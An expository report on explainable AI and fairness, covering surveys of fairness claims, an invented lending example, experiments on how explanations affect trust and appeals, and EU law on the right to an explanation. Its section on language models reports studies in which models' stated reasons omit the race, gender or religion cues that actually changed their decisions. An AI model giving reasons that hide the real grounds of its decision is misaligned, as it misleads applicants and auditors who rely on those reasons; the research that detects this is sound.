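A low attribution to a protected trait is therefore not sufficient for group fairness. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* that it is not necessary either. They cite both proxies and differences in base rates as reasons.

Suppose the lender could predict repayment perfectly and approved exactly the 550 applicants who would repay. Group membership would play no part in its decisions, but it would approve 60% of group A and 50% of group B. To equalise those rates, it would have to treat the groups differently, for instance by also approving 50 people from group B who would not repay. An accurate explanation of those 50 approvals would have to mention ethnic group. So if fairness means equal approval rates, the fairer rule has the higher attribution to the protected trait.

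Few people would want the lender to approve borrowers who are certain to default, but a similar problem can arise when the lender equalises true positive rates. Suppose it achieves a true positive rate of 90% in both groups by lowering the cut-off for group B from 9 points to 7. A southerner from group A who earns €40,000 scores 8, so the lender refuses her. The counterfactual explanation for this decision is that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to group B. Loi and colleagues point out that such an explanation can suggest unfairness when the lender uses group membership to make its error rates more equal.

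She may still object that her ethnic group is not a legitimate ground for refusing her a loan. The explanation provides the evidence she needs for this objection, but it doesn't show whether the lender treats the two groups equally.

Knowing the trait can also help correct an input that means different things for different groups. Deck and colleagues mention university admission tests, which some students can afford to prepare for and retake. Suppose a student's results vary between sittings with a standard deviation of 40 points. A student who takes the test three times and reports the best result will, on average, score about 34 points higher than an equally able student who takes it once. A university that knows which group can rarely afford a retake can adjust for this. Knowing how often each applicant took the test would be more useful, but the university may not have that information.

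### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

In a survey of 175 articles published from 2016 onwards, Deck and colleagues found some that treat a low attribution to protected traits as a guarantee of equal approval rates. They started with 1,003 records, up to September 2022, that mentioned fairness, AI and some form of explanation or transparency. They kept 122 and found the rest by following citations in both directions.

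They read each article for its claims about explanations and fairness and the evidence behind them. They first gave the claims very specific labels, then merged these step by step into seven categories and checked every claim again. The table lists the claims, slightly reworded, with the main caveat to each.

| Claim | Main caveat |
|---|---|
| Explanations help to achieve fairness in general | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and people can understand a model fully and still find it unfair |
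| People can use them to report whether a model meets a formal fairness criterion | Low attribution to a protected trait is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness |
| People can use them to find the sources of unfairness | The analyst must first choose a definition of fairness, and causal methods need strong assumptions |
| People can use them to reduce unfairness | Removing a trait leaves its proxies in place, and can make predictions worse for a group whose data follow a different pattern |
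| They help people to judge whether a system is fair | They can mislead, and a regulator who cares only about outcomes may not need them |
| They make people see a system as fairer | People may come to trust an unfair system |
| People can use them to apply their own ideas of fairness | Common methods do not give reviewers the information they need to correct unfair outcomes |

One group of researchers has built working software based on the fourth claim. It uses LIME to check whether a model relies on protected traits. If the model does, the software trains several models that each leave out some of these traits, then combines them into one that relies less on the traits. For the invented lender, the software would have nothing to remove, because ethnic group was never an input. Removing the postcode would help a great deal, but someone would first have to list postcode as a suspicious input.

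Deck and colleagues conclude that many of the claims are vague, lack a moral argument, or overstate what explanation methods can do. They had already excluded articles that linked explanations to fairness too vaguely to yield any claim, so the wider literature may be even vaguer. They do think explanations can help people check whether a model uses proper inputs, as long as someone justifies which inputs are proper. Other parts of a fair procedure require other measures, such as openness about values to show its ethical grounds and appeals to correct mistakes.

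The survey analyses what researchers say explanations can do. It does not measure how often explanations have uncovered discrimination, so better methods than those it criticises remain possible.

### Comparing explanations between groups

One such method is to compare the explanations that different groups receive. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey more than 300 publications on whether explanations treat groups equally. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in a protected trait. Both get the loan, but the explanations show that the model counted one applicant's debts more heavily against her and the other's income more heavily in her favour.

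Popoola and Sheppard propose a definition of fair explanations called *conditional invariance*. Explanations are fair if, among people who are alike in every feature relevant to the decision, apart from the protected trait and its proxies, each kind of explanation is equally common in every group.

The invented lender fails this test if the auditor treats the postcode as a proxy. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north at every income level. Among applicants who earn €35,000, most members of group A are told that a northern postcode got them the loan, and most members of group B are told that they needed to earn another €10,000. But if the auditor counts the postcode as a relevant feature, the lender passes, because people with the same income and postcode always get the same explanation. As with outcome tests, she has to decide whether the postcode is a legitimate input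 before she can get an answer from the method.

Popoola and Sheppard derive five requirements from their definition. Explanations should apply the same criteria to similar people, stay the same if only the protected trait changes, and have the same overall distribution in each group. Acting on them should be equally difficult for each group, and each group should be equally able to understand them. No existing measure covers the last requirement, since it depends on how well real readers understand an explanation.

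The requirement about cost is useful for the lender. An applicant who earns €28,000 needs to earn another €2,000 if she lives in the north and another €17,000 if she lives in the south. With the same regional shares as before, the average raise needed at this income is €5,000 for group A and €14,000 for group B. Each letter is true and none mentions ethnic group, but an auditor who collected the letters and knew each applicant's group would see the disparity at once. The letters would also show her where to look for its cause, which approval rates alone would not.

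Popoola and Sheppard warn that people can make an unfair model's explanations look harmless, and conclude that explanations obtained only from a model's inputs and outputs can never certify that its reasoning is fair. This is a good objection to using explanations to certify fairness, but a weaker one to using them to find faults. A counterfactual that depends on ethnic group is strong evidence that the model uses it, even though the absence of such a counterfactual proves little.

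### Tracing a measured gap to its causes

Another approach begins with a disparity that somebody has already measured and asks which inputs produced it. For the lender's scores the calculation is simple:

gap in average score = 2 × gap in average income (in units of €10,000) + 3 × gap in the share of northerners

If both groups earn the same on average, the gap between them is just the 1.8 points from the postcode bonus. If group B earned €5,000 less than group A, income would add 1 point to the gap, and the postcode would account for 1.8 of the 2.8 points, or 64%. Deck and colleagues cite methods that extend this idea to more complicated models and to formal measures of fairness. These methods explain the difference between the groups rather than a single decision, so they avoid the mistake of looking for the protected trait among the inputs.

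Causal methods go further and divide the influence of a trait into paths. At the lender, ethnic group might affect the decision directly, or indirectly through income or postcode. *PopResume* (2026) applies this analysis to software that scores résumés. In many tests of such software, researchers insert a name or another sign of identity into an existing résumé. This breaks the natural links between a person's background and the rest of the résumé, so the tests cannot show which path a disparity takes. The PopResume data set preserves those links. According to a later study of hiring, this data set lets researchers separate disparities that arise through qualifications from those that arise through demographic proxies.

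The distinction matters because the two kinds of disparity call for different remedies. But to draw it, the analyst needs a causal model, which others may dispute. If jobs in the north are more secure, living there could make borrowers more likely to repay, and part of the postcode's effect would reflect a real qualification for the loan. The analyst cannot tell from the lender's records alone whether living there has this effect.

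### Reasons that language models state

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can read a whole application and write out its reasons in ordinary sentences. This looks like a large improvement on a list of weights. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) acknowledges that lenders do not usually let such a model decide on loans by itself, but researchers have begun to test what would happen if they did. They give the model matched applications and check whether its stated reasons mention the detail that changed the decision.

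In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen real résumés under names that suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. With short instructions and a warning against bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

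Karvonen and Marks then searched the stated reasons for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and a second language model, and found none. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes longer reasoning before it answers. In one scenario, it recommended 10% to 11% more interviews for Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed the decision, but the reasoning never mentioned either.

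Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for such biases without deciding beforehand what to look for. Their software works as follows:

1. A language model reads a few applications and suggests features that might affect the decision, such as religion or the formality of the writing.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without.
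3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. The software reports an unstated bias if the difference in decisions is statistically significant and the reasons cite the feature in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

They applied it to seven models, with 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The unstated biases they found shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Some concerned gender, race or religion, while others were less expected, such as a preference for formally written loan applications.

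Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the applicant's debts, relative to income, as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but as outweighed by good creditworthiness in the approval. Across all 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasons in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. An applicant who read the rejection would see her debts stated correctly, but could not know that the model had approved someone else with the same debts.

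To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly, and the software detected 85% of them. Real biases may be harder to isolate because the rewritten applications sometimes differ in more than the intended feature. The software discarded 42% of the suggested features for this reason.

#### How often reasons and decisions agree

Stated reasons have some value. In the same study, demographic details appeared far more often in Grok 4.1 Fast's responses than in those of the other models. One race-related feature appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But mentioning a demographic detail does not by itself show discrimination. Grok's admissions responses sometimes treated a candidate's background as a point in their favour, while its loan responses noted such details and described them as irrelevant. A reader would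 have to test the loan decisions to find out whether the details had in fact made no difference.

Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares LLMs' explanations of how each input affects their output with attributions calculated by SHAP. The two often agree, but in one model's explanation high debt counted against borrowers, while SHAP indicated that it raised their scores. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five models. The correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases, which means that bias in the reasoning accounted for less than 36% of the variation in the bias of the answers.

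Asking for reasons can also change the decisions. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points when three leading models answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the instructions called for a very selective process. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short rationale before the verdict did not reliably make models fairer and made some more biased. An employer therefore cannot assume that the software treats people the same way when it gives reasons as when it doesn't.

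#### What many reasons show together

Denial reasons are more informative when an auditor compares many of them. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied a problem similar to the lender's postcode problem. They took real American mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a second version of each, keeping the applicant's finances but replacing the neighbourhood data with data from a mostly white area of the same city with a similar income level. Four fairly small language models judged 8,373 such pairs and chose from nine standard reasons for any refusal.

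Three of the models refused the original versions clearly more often than the altered ones. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both at almost the same rate, so an ordinary outcome test would have found little wrong with it.

Mistral's reasons for refusal revealed a disparity that its approval rates barely showed. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the altered version. It chose "Other", which gives an applicant nothing to contest, for 51.3% of the originals and only 7.7% of the altered versions.

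The stated reasons did not reveal the true grounds, however. A finance model based on Llama cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit histories. An applicant could challenge that reason as unfounded but would not learn that the neighbourhood data had prompted it. Instructions to avoid bias sometimes made the reasons vaguer. With one such instruction, Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer specific reasons for minority neighbourhoods and chose "Other" more often.

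These figures may exaggerate what would happen at a real lender. The applications lacked credit scores and savings, which could have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. They also stated the share of minority residents outright. Agarwal and colleagues did not test any large commercial models.

Comparing reasons can miss a bias as well. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history but different signs of gender and ethnic group. The models estimated a salary for each version and wrote a short recommendation. All five gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The recommendations didn't clearly reveal this bias. They described the female versions as warmer and less assertive, but mostly by echoing words the researchers had put into the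 résumés, such as "empathetic" in the female versions and "decisive" in the male ones.

When both versions used the same descriptive words, three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter still gave a higher salary to the candidate with a male name, title and pronouns. The name, title and pronouns seldom made a detectable difference to how warm or assertive the candidate sounded, so an auditor who compared only the wording could easily have missed their effect on salary.

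An auditor also cannot guess in advance which group a model will favour. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* reports that several models treated minority loan applicants worse. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on hiring and found that the direction of bias had reversed over time. Models from 2024 onwards either showed no racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 percentage points. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) also found an advantage for Black and female candidates, but a penalty for disabled candidates. An auditor who checked the stated reasons only for familiar prejudices would miss some of these biases.

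### Looking inside the model

Developers can examine a model's internal calculations instead of its stated reasons. Karvonen and Marks examined four models whose weights are public. They recorded the models' internal activity for applications that suggested different races or genders, and calculated the average difference. They then shifted the models' internal representation of every candidate to the midpoint of that difference during résumé screening, so that the models could no longer easily distinguish the groups. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always fell below 2.5. The correction also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a university's alumni network. It reduced scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

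This is good evidence that looking inside a model can help repair a fault. But Karvonen and Marks relied on comparing the decisions both to find the fault and to confirm that the repair had worked.

Evidence from inside a model can also point to a trait that does not affect its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave language models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The models approved both groups at the same rate. Internally, the difference between the two versions grew through most stages of the calculation, and a tool that links internal activity to recognisable concepts could not trace it to specific features. Tripathy and Buckmann consider this internal difference a risk and want auditors to test both outputs and internals. But an auditor who saw only the internals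 might have accused the models of a bias that their decisions did not show.

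## Does transparency make decisions fairer or only seem fairer?

An explanation can change how an applicant feels about being refused a loan even if the lender decides the same way as before. *Perceived fairness* is how fair people think a decision, or the process behind it, is. *Measured fairness* is assessed from the decisions themselves, using measures such as the gap in approval rates between two groups or the number of reliable borrowers the lender refuses.

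*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) draws on three kinds of justice from social science. Distributive justice concerns who gets what, procedural justice concerns whether the process is transparent, consistent and impartial, and interactional justice concerns whether people get adequate explanations and respectful treatment. A lender can improve interactional justice by writing kinder letters, without approving more applicants. Conversely, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) points out that people may see a process that is fair by some objective standard as unfair when they cannot understand it or hold anyone to account.

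Making decisions seem fairer without making them fairer can harm the people it reassures. The invented lender refuses 130 applicants who would have repaid. Suppose 40% of them, or 52 people, would appeal and win if their letters gave no reasons. If a considerate explanation persuades a quarter of those 52 not to appeal, 13 people lose loans they would otherwise have got. The lender would see fewer complaints and happier applicants, and might conclude that its decisions had improved.

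Fewer appeals can be a good thing, since the lender also refuses 365 people who would not have repaid. A useful explanation would discourage those people from appealing and encourage the 130 to do so, so the total number of appeals is a poor measure of whether explanations work. Deck and colleagues warned in their survey that explanations may lead people to trust an unfair system, and several experiments give some idea of how serious that danger is.

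### Having a say over the result

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) had 71 people in 23 groups divide snacks and drinks, which they kept. Each person gave points to the items, and a website called Spliddit proposed a division. Its algorithm adds up the points each person gave to the items they would receive, and looks for the division where the product of these totals is highest.

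The participants rated the result three times on a scale from 1 to 7. They first rated it after seeing only who got what. They rated it again after seeing a step-by-step account of the algorithm's rule and a table of everyone's points and items. They gave the last rating after trying out other divisions on screen and discussing them as a group, when they could also change the result. The average ratings across all 71 people were as follows.

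| Rating after | Fairness of own share | Fairness of the whole division |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's result | 5.38 | 4.79 |
| The explanations | 5.19 | 5.04 |
| Discussion and the chance to change the result | 6.00 | 5.92 |

The explanations made little difference to fairness ratings on average, because they raised some participants' ratings and lowered others'. Some participants had felt sorry for a neighbour who got unpopular items, then learned that he wanted them. Others justifiably lowered their ratings after discovering that somebody had received about a third as many points as they had.

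The study is sometimes cited as showing that explaining a rule does not make it seem fairer. That finding comes from the interviews, in which participants said the explanation of the rule had not by itself made them see the result as fair. The second survey came after both explanations, so it cannot separate their effects.

Discussion and control clearly raised the ratings, although only five of the 23 groups changed anything. An invented example suggests why. One person gives 800 points to a chocolate bar and 200 to a bag of crisps, and another gives them 600 and 400. The algorithm gives the chocolate to the first person and the crisps to the second, for 800 and 400 points. The second person may object to the gap of 400, but swapping would give them 200 and 600 points, which leaves the gap just as large and lowers the total. Seventeen participants said they came to accept the result because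 exploring the alternatives had shown them the limits of what was possible. The division stayed the same, but their perception of it changed after they had tested it against the alternatives.

Being heard also mattered; participants said that talking brought out the reasons behind the points, such as one woman wanting an item for her flight. The design cannot show how much of the improvement came from talking rather than from the power to change the result. Every group also went through the stages in the same order, so control might have worked less well without the explanations before it.

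The explanations had two effects that could be harmful elsewhere. Twelve participants came to blame themselves or each other, rather than the algorithm, for bad results. One said that if a result feels unfair, "that's your fault". A lender could likewise use an explanation to make applicants feel responsible for their incomes and distract them from its choice to reward northern postcodes. The points also made some people reluctant to change the algorithm's division. In one group, someone wanted to give an item to a person who valued it more, but a third member objected that this would lower the giver's score, and they left the division as it was.

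### Do people want appeals because they correct mistakes?

Lee and colleagues call the power to appeal or change a result *outcome control*. *Voice* is the chance to express an opinion, whether or not it changes anything. Lind and colleagues had earlier found that people judged a decision fairer if they could speak, even when they spoke too late to affect it. An institution could therefore raise its fairness ratings by offering a complaints form, even if nobody reads the complaints.

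*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested whether people want procedures mainly because procedures correct mistakes. In the study, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between pairs of hiring systems with randomly assigned features. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that someone chose a system.

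| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| The system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
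| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

If appeals always succeeded for qualified applicants, they would overturn wrongful rejections for 30 in every 100 of them at the higher error rate and 10 in every 100 at the lower one. People who wanted appeals only to correct these errors should value them far more at the higher rate. But the value people placed on an appeal hardly differed between the two rates, and Wang and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than 3 percentage points in either direction.

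People may value an appeal partly as a sign of respect. Wang and colleagues also allow that applicants may doubt whether appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system performs better than its stated error rate suggests. The choices were hypothetical, and the appeals took no time or effort. Still, the results are a reason not to design a system by popularity alone. The bias audit added least to a system's popularity, but an auditor with the right records could find the lender's 30-point gap in true positive rates, which no single applicant can see.

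Satisfaction is also hard to infer from how many people use a system. About 8% of the job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it. Someone who needs a job or a loan may have little choice.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

The same problem arises in courts, where the stakes are higher. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that ordinary people see proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than proceedings before a human one. Giving litigants a hearing and making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the difference. Neither step guarantees a more accurate ruling, since an AI judge could hold a hearing and ignore what was said.

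ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, reports an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case that was decided with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 4.22 with an explanation and 2.82 without one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

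The most worrying result is that a general account of how an AI works reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation itself (0.80 points compared with 0.93), although a general account contains no evidence about whether the AI got a particular case right. The researchers report that feeling respected explained 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. They see the findings as a way for courts to strengthen trust, and courts do owe people respect. But the averages combine litigants who had good grounds for an appeal with those who did not, so they cannot show which of them the explanations discouraged.

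*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* identifies two benefits of being able to contest a ruling: it can correct errors, and it respects litigants' dignity. A litigant who drops a justified appeal because the court explained its software politely loses the chance to have the error corrected. If the explanation gave her no real basis for judging the ruling, she has arguably lost some of the respect as well.

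### Warnings about biased advice

Explanations may do more for measured fairness when they go to the people who decide. Daish, Dix and colleagues tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) with 48 non-expert Americans, half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. Participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles came from the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute. The researchers copied each criminal history across both ethnic groups and both sexes, so neither trait helped predict who had reoffended.

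Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order:

- In the first, they made 8 decisions without help.
- In the second, they made 16 decisions with a recommendation from an AI to grant or deny parole.
- In the third, they made 32 decisions with a recommendation and a chart that warned how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group, and which inputs contributed to this.

The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, making half of them right in every group, and generated the warnings at random. This kept the advice from favouring anyone, but it also meant participants could learn nothing true from the advice or the warnings.

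The researchers calculated how differently each participant treated the two ethnic groups, and how differently they treated the two sexes, ignoring the direction of the gap. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. The last row gives the calculated gap in accuracy that chance alone would produce for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, as the participants were.

| Gap | No help, 8 decisions | Advice, 16 decisions | Advice and warning, 32 decisions |
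|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by ethnic group | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Share denied parole, by ethnic group | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Share denied parole, by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| False positive rate, by ethnic group | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| False positive rate, by sex | 29.2 | 22.9 | 12.9 |
| *Accuracy gap expected from chance* | *27* | *19* | *14* |

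Seven of the ten gaps that Daish and colleagues tested differed significantly between the conditions. But the gaps should shrink anyway, because the number of decisions doubles from each condition to the next. With eight decisions, a participant sees four candidates from each ethnic group. If she gets three right in one group and two in the other, her gap is 25 points, even if she has no prejudice. Over 32 decisions, such chance differences tend to even out.

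Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the differing numbers of decisions. But the accuracy gaps in the table are no larger than chance would produce in every condition, so they are weak evidence that the warnings reduced bias. The evidence is weaker still because the gaps between men and women shrank about as much, although the warnings concerned only ethnic bias. Giving participants the same number of decisions in every condition would have avoided the problem.

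The paper is also inconsistent about whether the warnings improved fairness more than advice alone. Its abstract calls the improvement marginal, while its conclusion calls it significant. The significance tests for the gaps compare all three conditions at once, and the paper does not separately test warnings against advice alone, so the claim of a significant improvement has no direct support.

The other results are mixed:

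- *Accuracy* stayed at about 60% in all three conditions.
- *Correct denials*, the share of people denied parole who did reoffend, rose from 45% without help to 53% with advice and 63% with warnings. The first figure is odd. Half of the candidates reoffended, so denying parole at random would give about 50%, and these participants were right more often than chance overall. One possible cause is that people who denied parole to nobody counted as zero, which would happen less often over more decisions.
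- *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine too readily, did not clearly change. Participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without warnings and 57% with them.
- *Usability* fell from 76 out of 100 without help to 73 with advice and 65 with warnings.

Participants were right 65% of the time about how much bias a chart showed and 60% of the time about which group it affected. Many of them therefore misread the warning they were given.

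### When people overrule the software

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) examined how perceived fairness relates to whether people follow an AI's recommendations. Participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies, with an AI's recommendation and an explanation of which features had influenced it. The explanations affected how fair the AI seemed, which was related to how often participants followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help participants tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

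In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted features relevant to the task. The participants suspected bias, but their decisions in these cases were no more accurate. Explanations that looked relevant to the task led people to rely on the AI in ways that reinforced errors in line with gender stereotypes. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that such explanations are not a reliable way to make outcomes fairer.

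A suspicious underwriter could still narrow a gap between groups. The lender refuses 325 people from group B, of whom 100 would repay. Suppose its underwriters see that postcodes influenced these decisions and overturn a fifth of them, without knowing who would repay. On average, they approve 20 people who would repay and 45 who would not. Group B's approval rate rises from 35% to 48%, and the gap to group A falls from 31 points to 18. The share of group B's approved borrowers who repay falls from 86% to 71%. Whether this is fairer depends on the measure of fairness, and 45 people would have loans they cannot repay.

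### What people notice in fairness figures

People may also misunderstand fairness figures, not just explanations of single decisions. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard for software that recommends vacancies to job seekers. The dashboard compares groups on four measures, including how often the software suggests vacancies to them, and combines these into an overall score. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and put known biases into the data, then asked 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to look for them.

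The 70 participants were asked to pick a trait, such as age, and name the group that fared worst. Forty-two answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers (typically "gender" instead of "women"), and 14 were wrong. People who spent longer on the task did better, but scores on a test of how the dashboard worked made no detectable difference. Verheyden and colleagues attribute this to the dashboard's layout, which lets users see at a glance which groups score worst without needing to know what the measures mean.

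Participants' median test score was low, at 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. How well they thought they understood the dashboard was only weakly related to these scores and much more closely related to how familiar they already felt with fairness measures. Seven participants named a diagram of possible causes as the most helpful part, but only two of them used it when they had to look for the cause of a bias.

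A dashboard like this could help a member of the public notice that the lender approves fewer people from group B. Deciding whether equal approval rates matter more than equal error rates is harder, and someone who feels confident but has misunderstood the measures could push that debate in the wrong direction. Verheyden and colleagues suggest putting short quiz questions into such tools. A regulator could likewise test whether readers can answer questions about the lender's disclosures, instead of asking whether they found them clear.

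### Trained staff and real cases

Several of these experiments used random assignment, so they are good evidence that an explanation or procedure can change what people feel or choose. It is less clear how large the effects are outside the experiments. Participants who imagined losing a court case had no lawyer to pay, and those who decided invented parole cases would not meet the prisoner or his victim. Lee and colleagues' groups divided snacks among themselves and could renegotiate the result, which a refused borrower cannot do with other applicants.

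Trained staff might handle explanations better than volunteers, because they know the work and may see how their decisions turn out. They might also stop noticing a warning that appears on every file. In the dashboard study, human resources employees did no better than job seekers, and those with more years in the job were no better at finding the bias, which is a little evidence against relying on experience. But most of these employees were using the tool for the first time, and they could improve with regular use. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers deferred to the recommendations they were supposed to check, or made them less accurate.

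There is little evidence from real cases to settle this question. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the British justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them. Evaluators had mostly measured efficiency and how well the tools did their tasks.

The lender could run a more informative test by giving reasons to a random half of the applicants it refuses and no reasons to the rest, and inviting both halves to appeal. It would count the appeals and the mistakes they uncovered, such as mistyped incomes. If applicants given reasons appealed half as often but their appeals uncovered just as many mistakes, the reasons would mainly have spared people hopeless challenges. If their appeals also uncovered fewer mistakes, applicants with a good case would be giving up, however fair they thought the lender was.

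## What the law requires to be disclosed, and to whom

The lender could hardly run that test in the European Union or the United States, because the law in both entitles most refused borrowers to reasons, at least if they ask. Other laws require records for a regulator, figures for the public or advance notice to employees. The laws also differ in how far they let a company refuse disclosure because its method is secret.

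### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and it usually lets the person put her case to a human and contest the result. It also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this phrase created a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, thought the law required less than they recommended. The EU's highest court interpreted the law more broadly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

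The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit standing automatically and found it too low. When the data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain, the bureau pleaded trade secrecy. It had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

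In October 2019 an Austrian court held that the bureau had broken the law. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, thought CK had already received enough information and did nothing, so she sued again. The administrative court in Vienna asked an expert what the bureau would have to hand over. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also included the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Viennese court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

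The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation. A company must describe, briefly and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand how the company used the data. The main argument was that people cannot properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

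Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. But complex software does not excuse a company from the duty. The court suggested that the Viennese judges might find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the court mentioned as one option but did not require. vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* notes that the judgment does not specify which information an explanation must contain.

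If the invented lender tells the southern applicant, who earns €40,000, that she would have got the loan with €45,000, that counterfactual is true but probably not enough by itself, because she would not learn that the lender also used her postcode. The duty to reveal which data it used therefore limits the lender's freedom to mention only the least embarrassing input. It could comply in a few words: "You get 2 points for every €10,000 of income and 3 for a northern postcode. You scored 8 and needed 9." For a rule this short, explaining one decision discloses the whole rule, and the court's objection to complex formulas hardly applies.

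The judgment mainly serves the demand for usable reasons and helps less with the demand for legitimate grounds. The applicant learns that her postcode counted and can object to that. But the judgment refers to guidelines that let a company state either its rationale or its criteria, so a lender that states its criteria may not also have to defend them.

#### Secrets shown to a judge

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The lender's formula might qualify. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or data protection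 authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that CK's expert wanted.

This arrangement resembles de Laat's conclusion that oversight bodies should have full access and the public should not, except that here the judge can pass on part of what the company discloses. It deals fairly well with a company that exaggerates its need for secrecy, and it lets someone check whether an explanation is true, which CK could not do alone. The court said that if the bureau really had two profiles of her, it must explain how it arrived at the one that led to the refusal.

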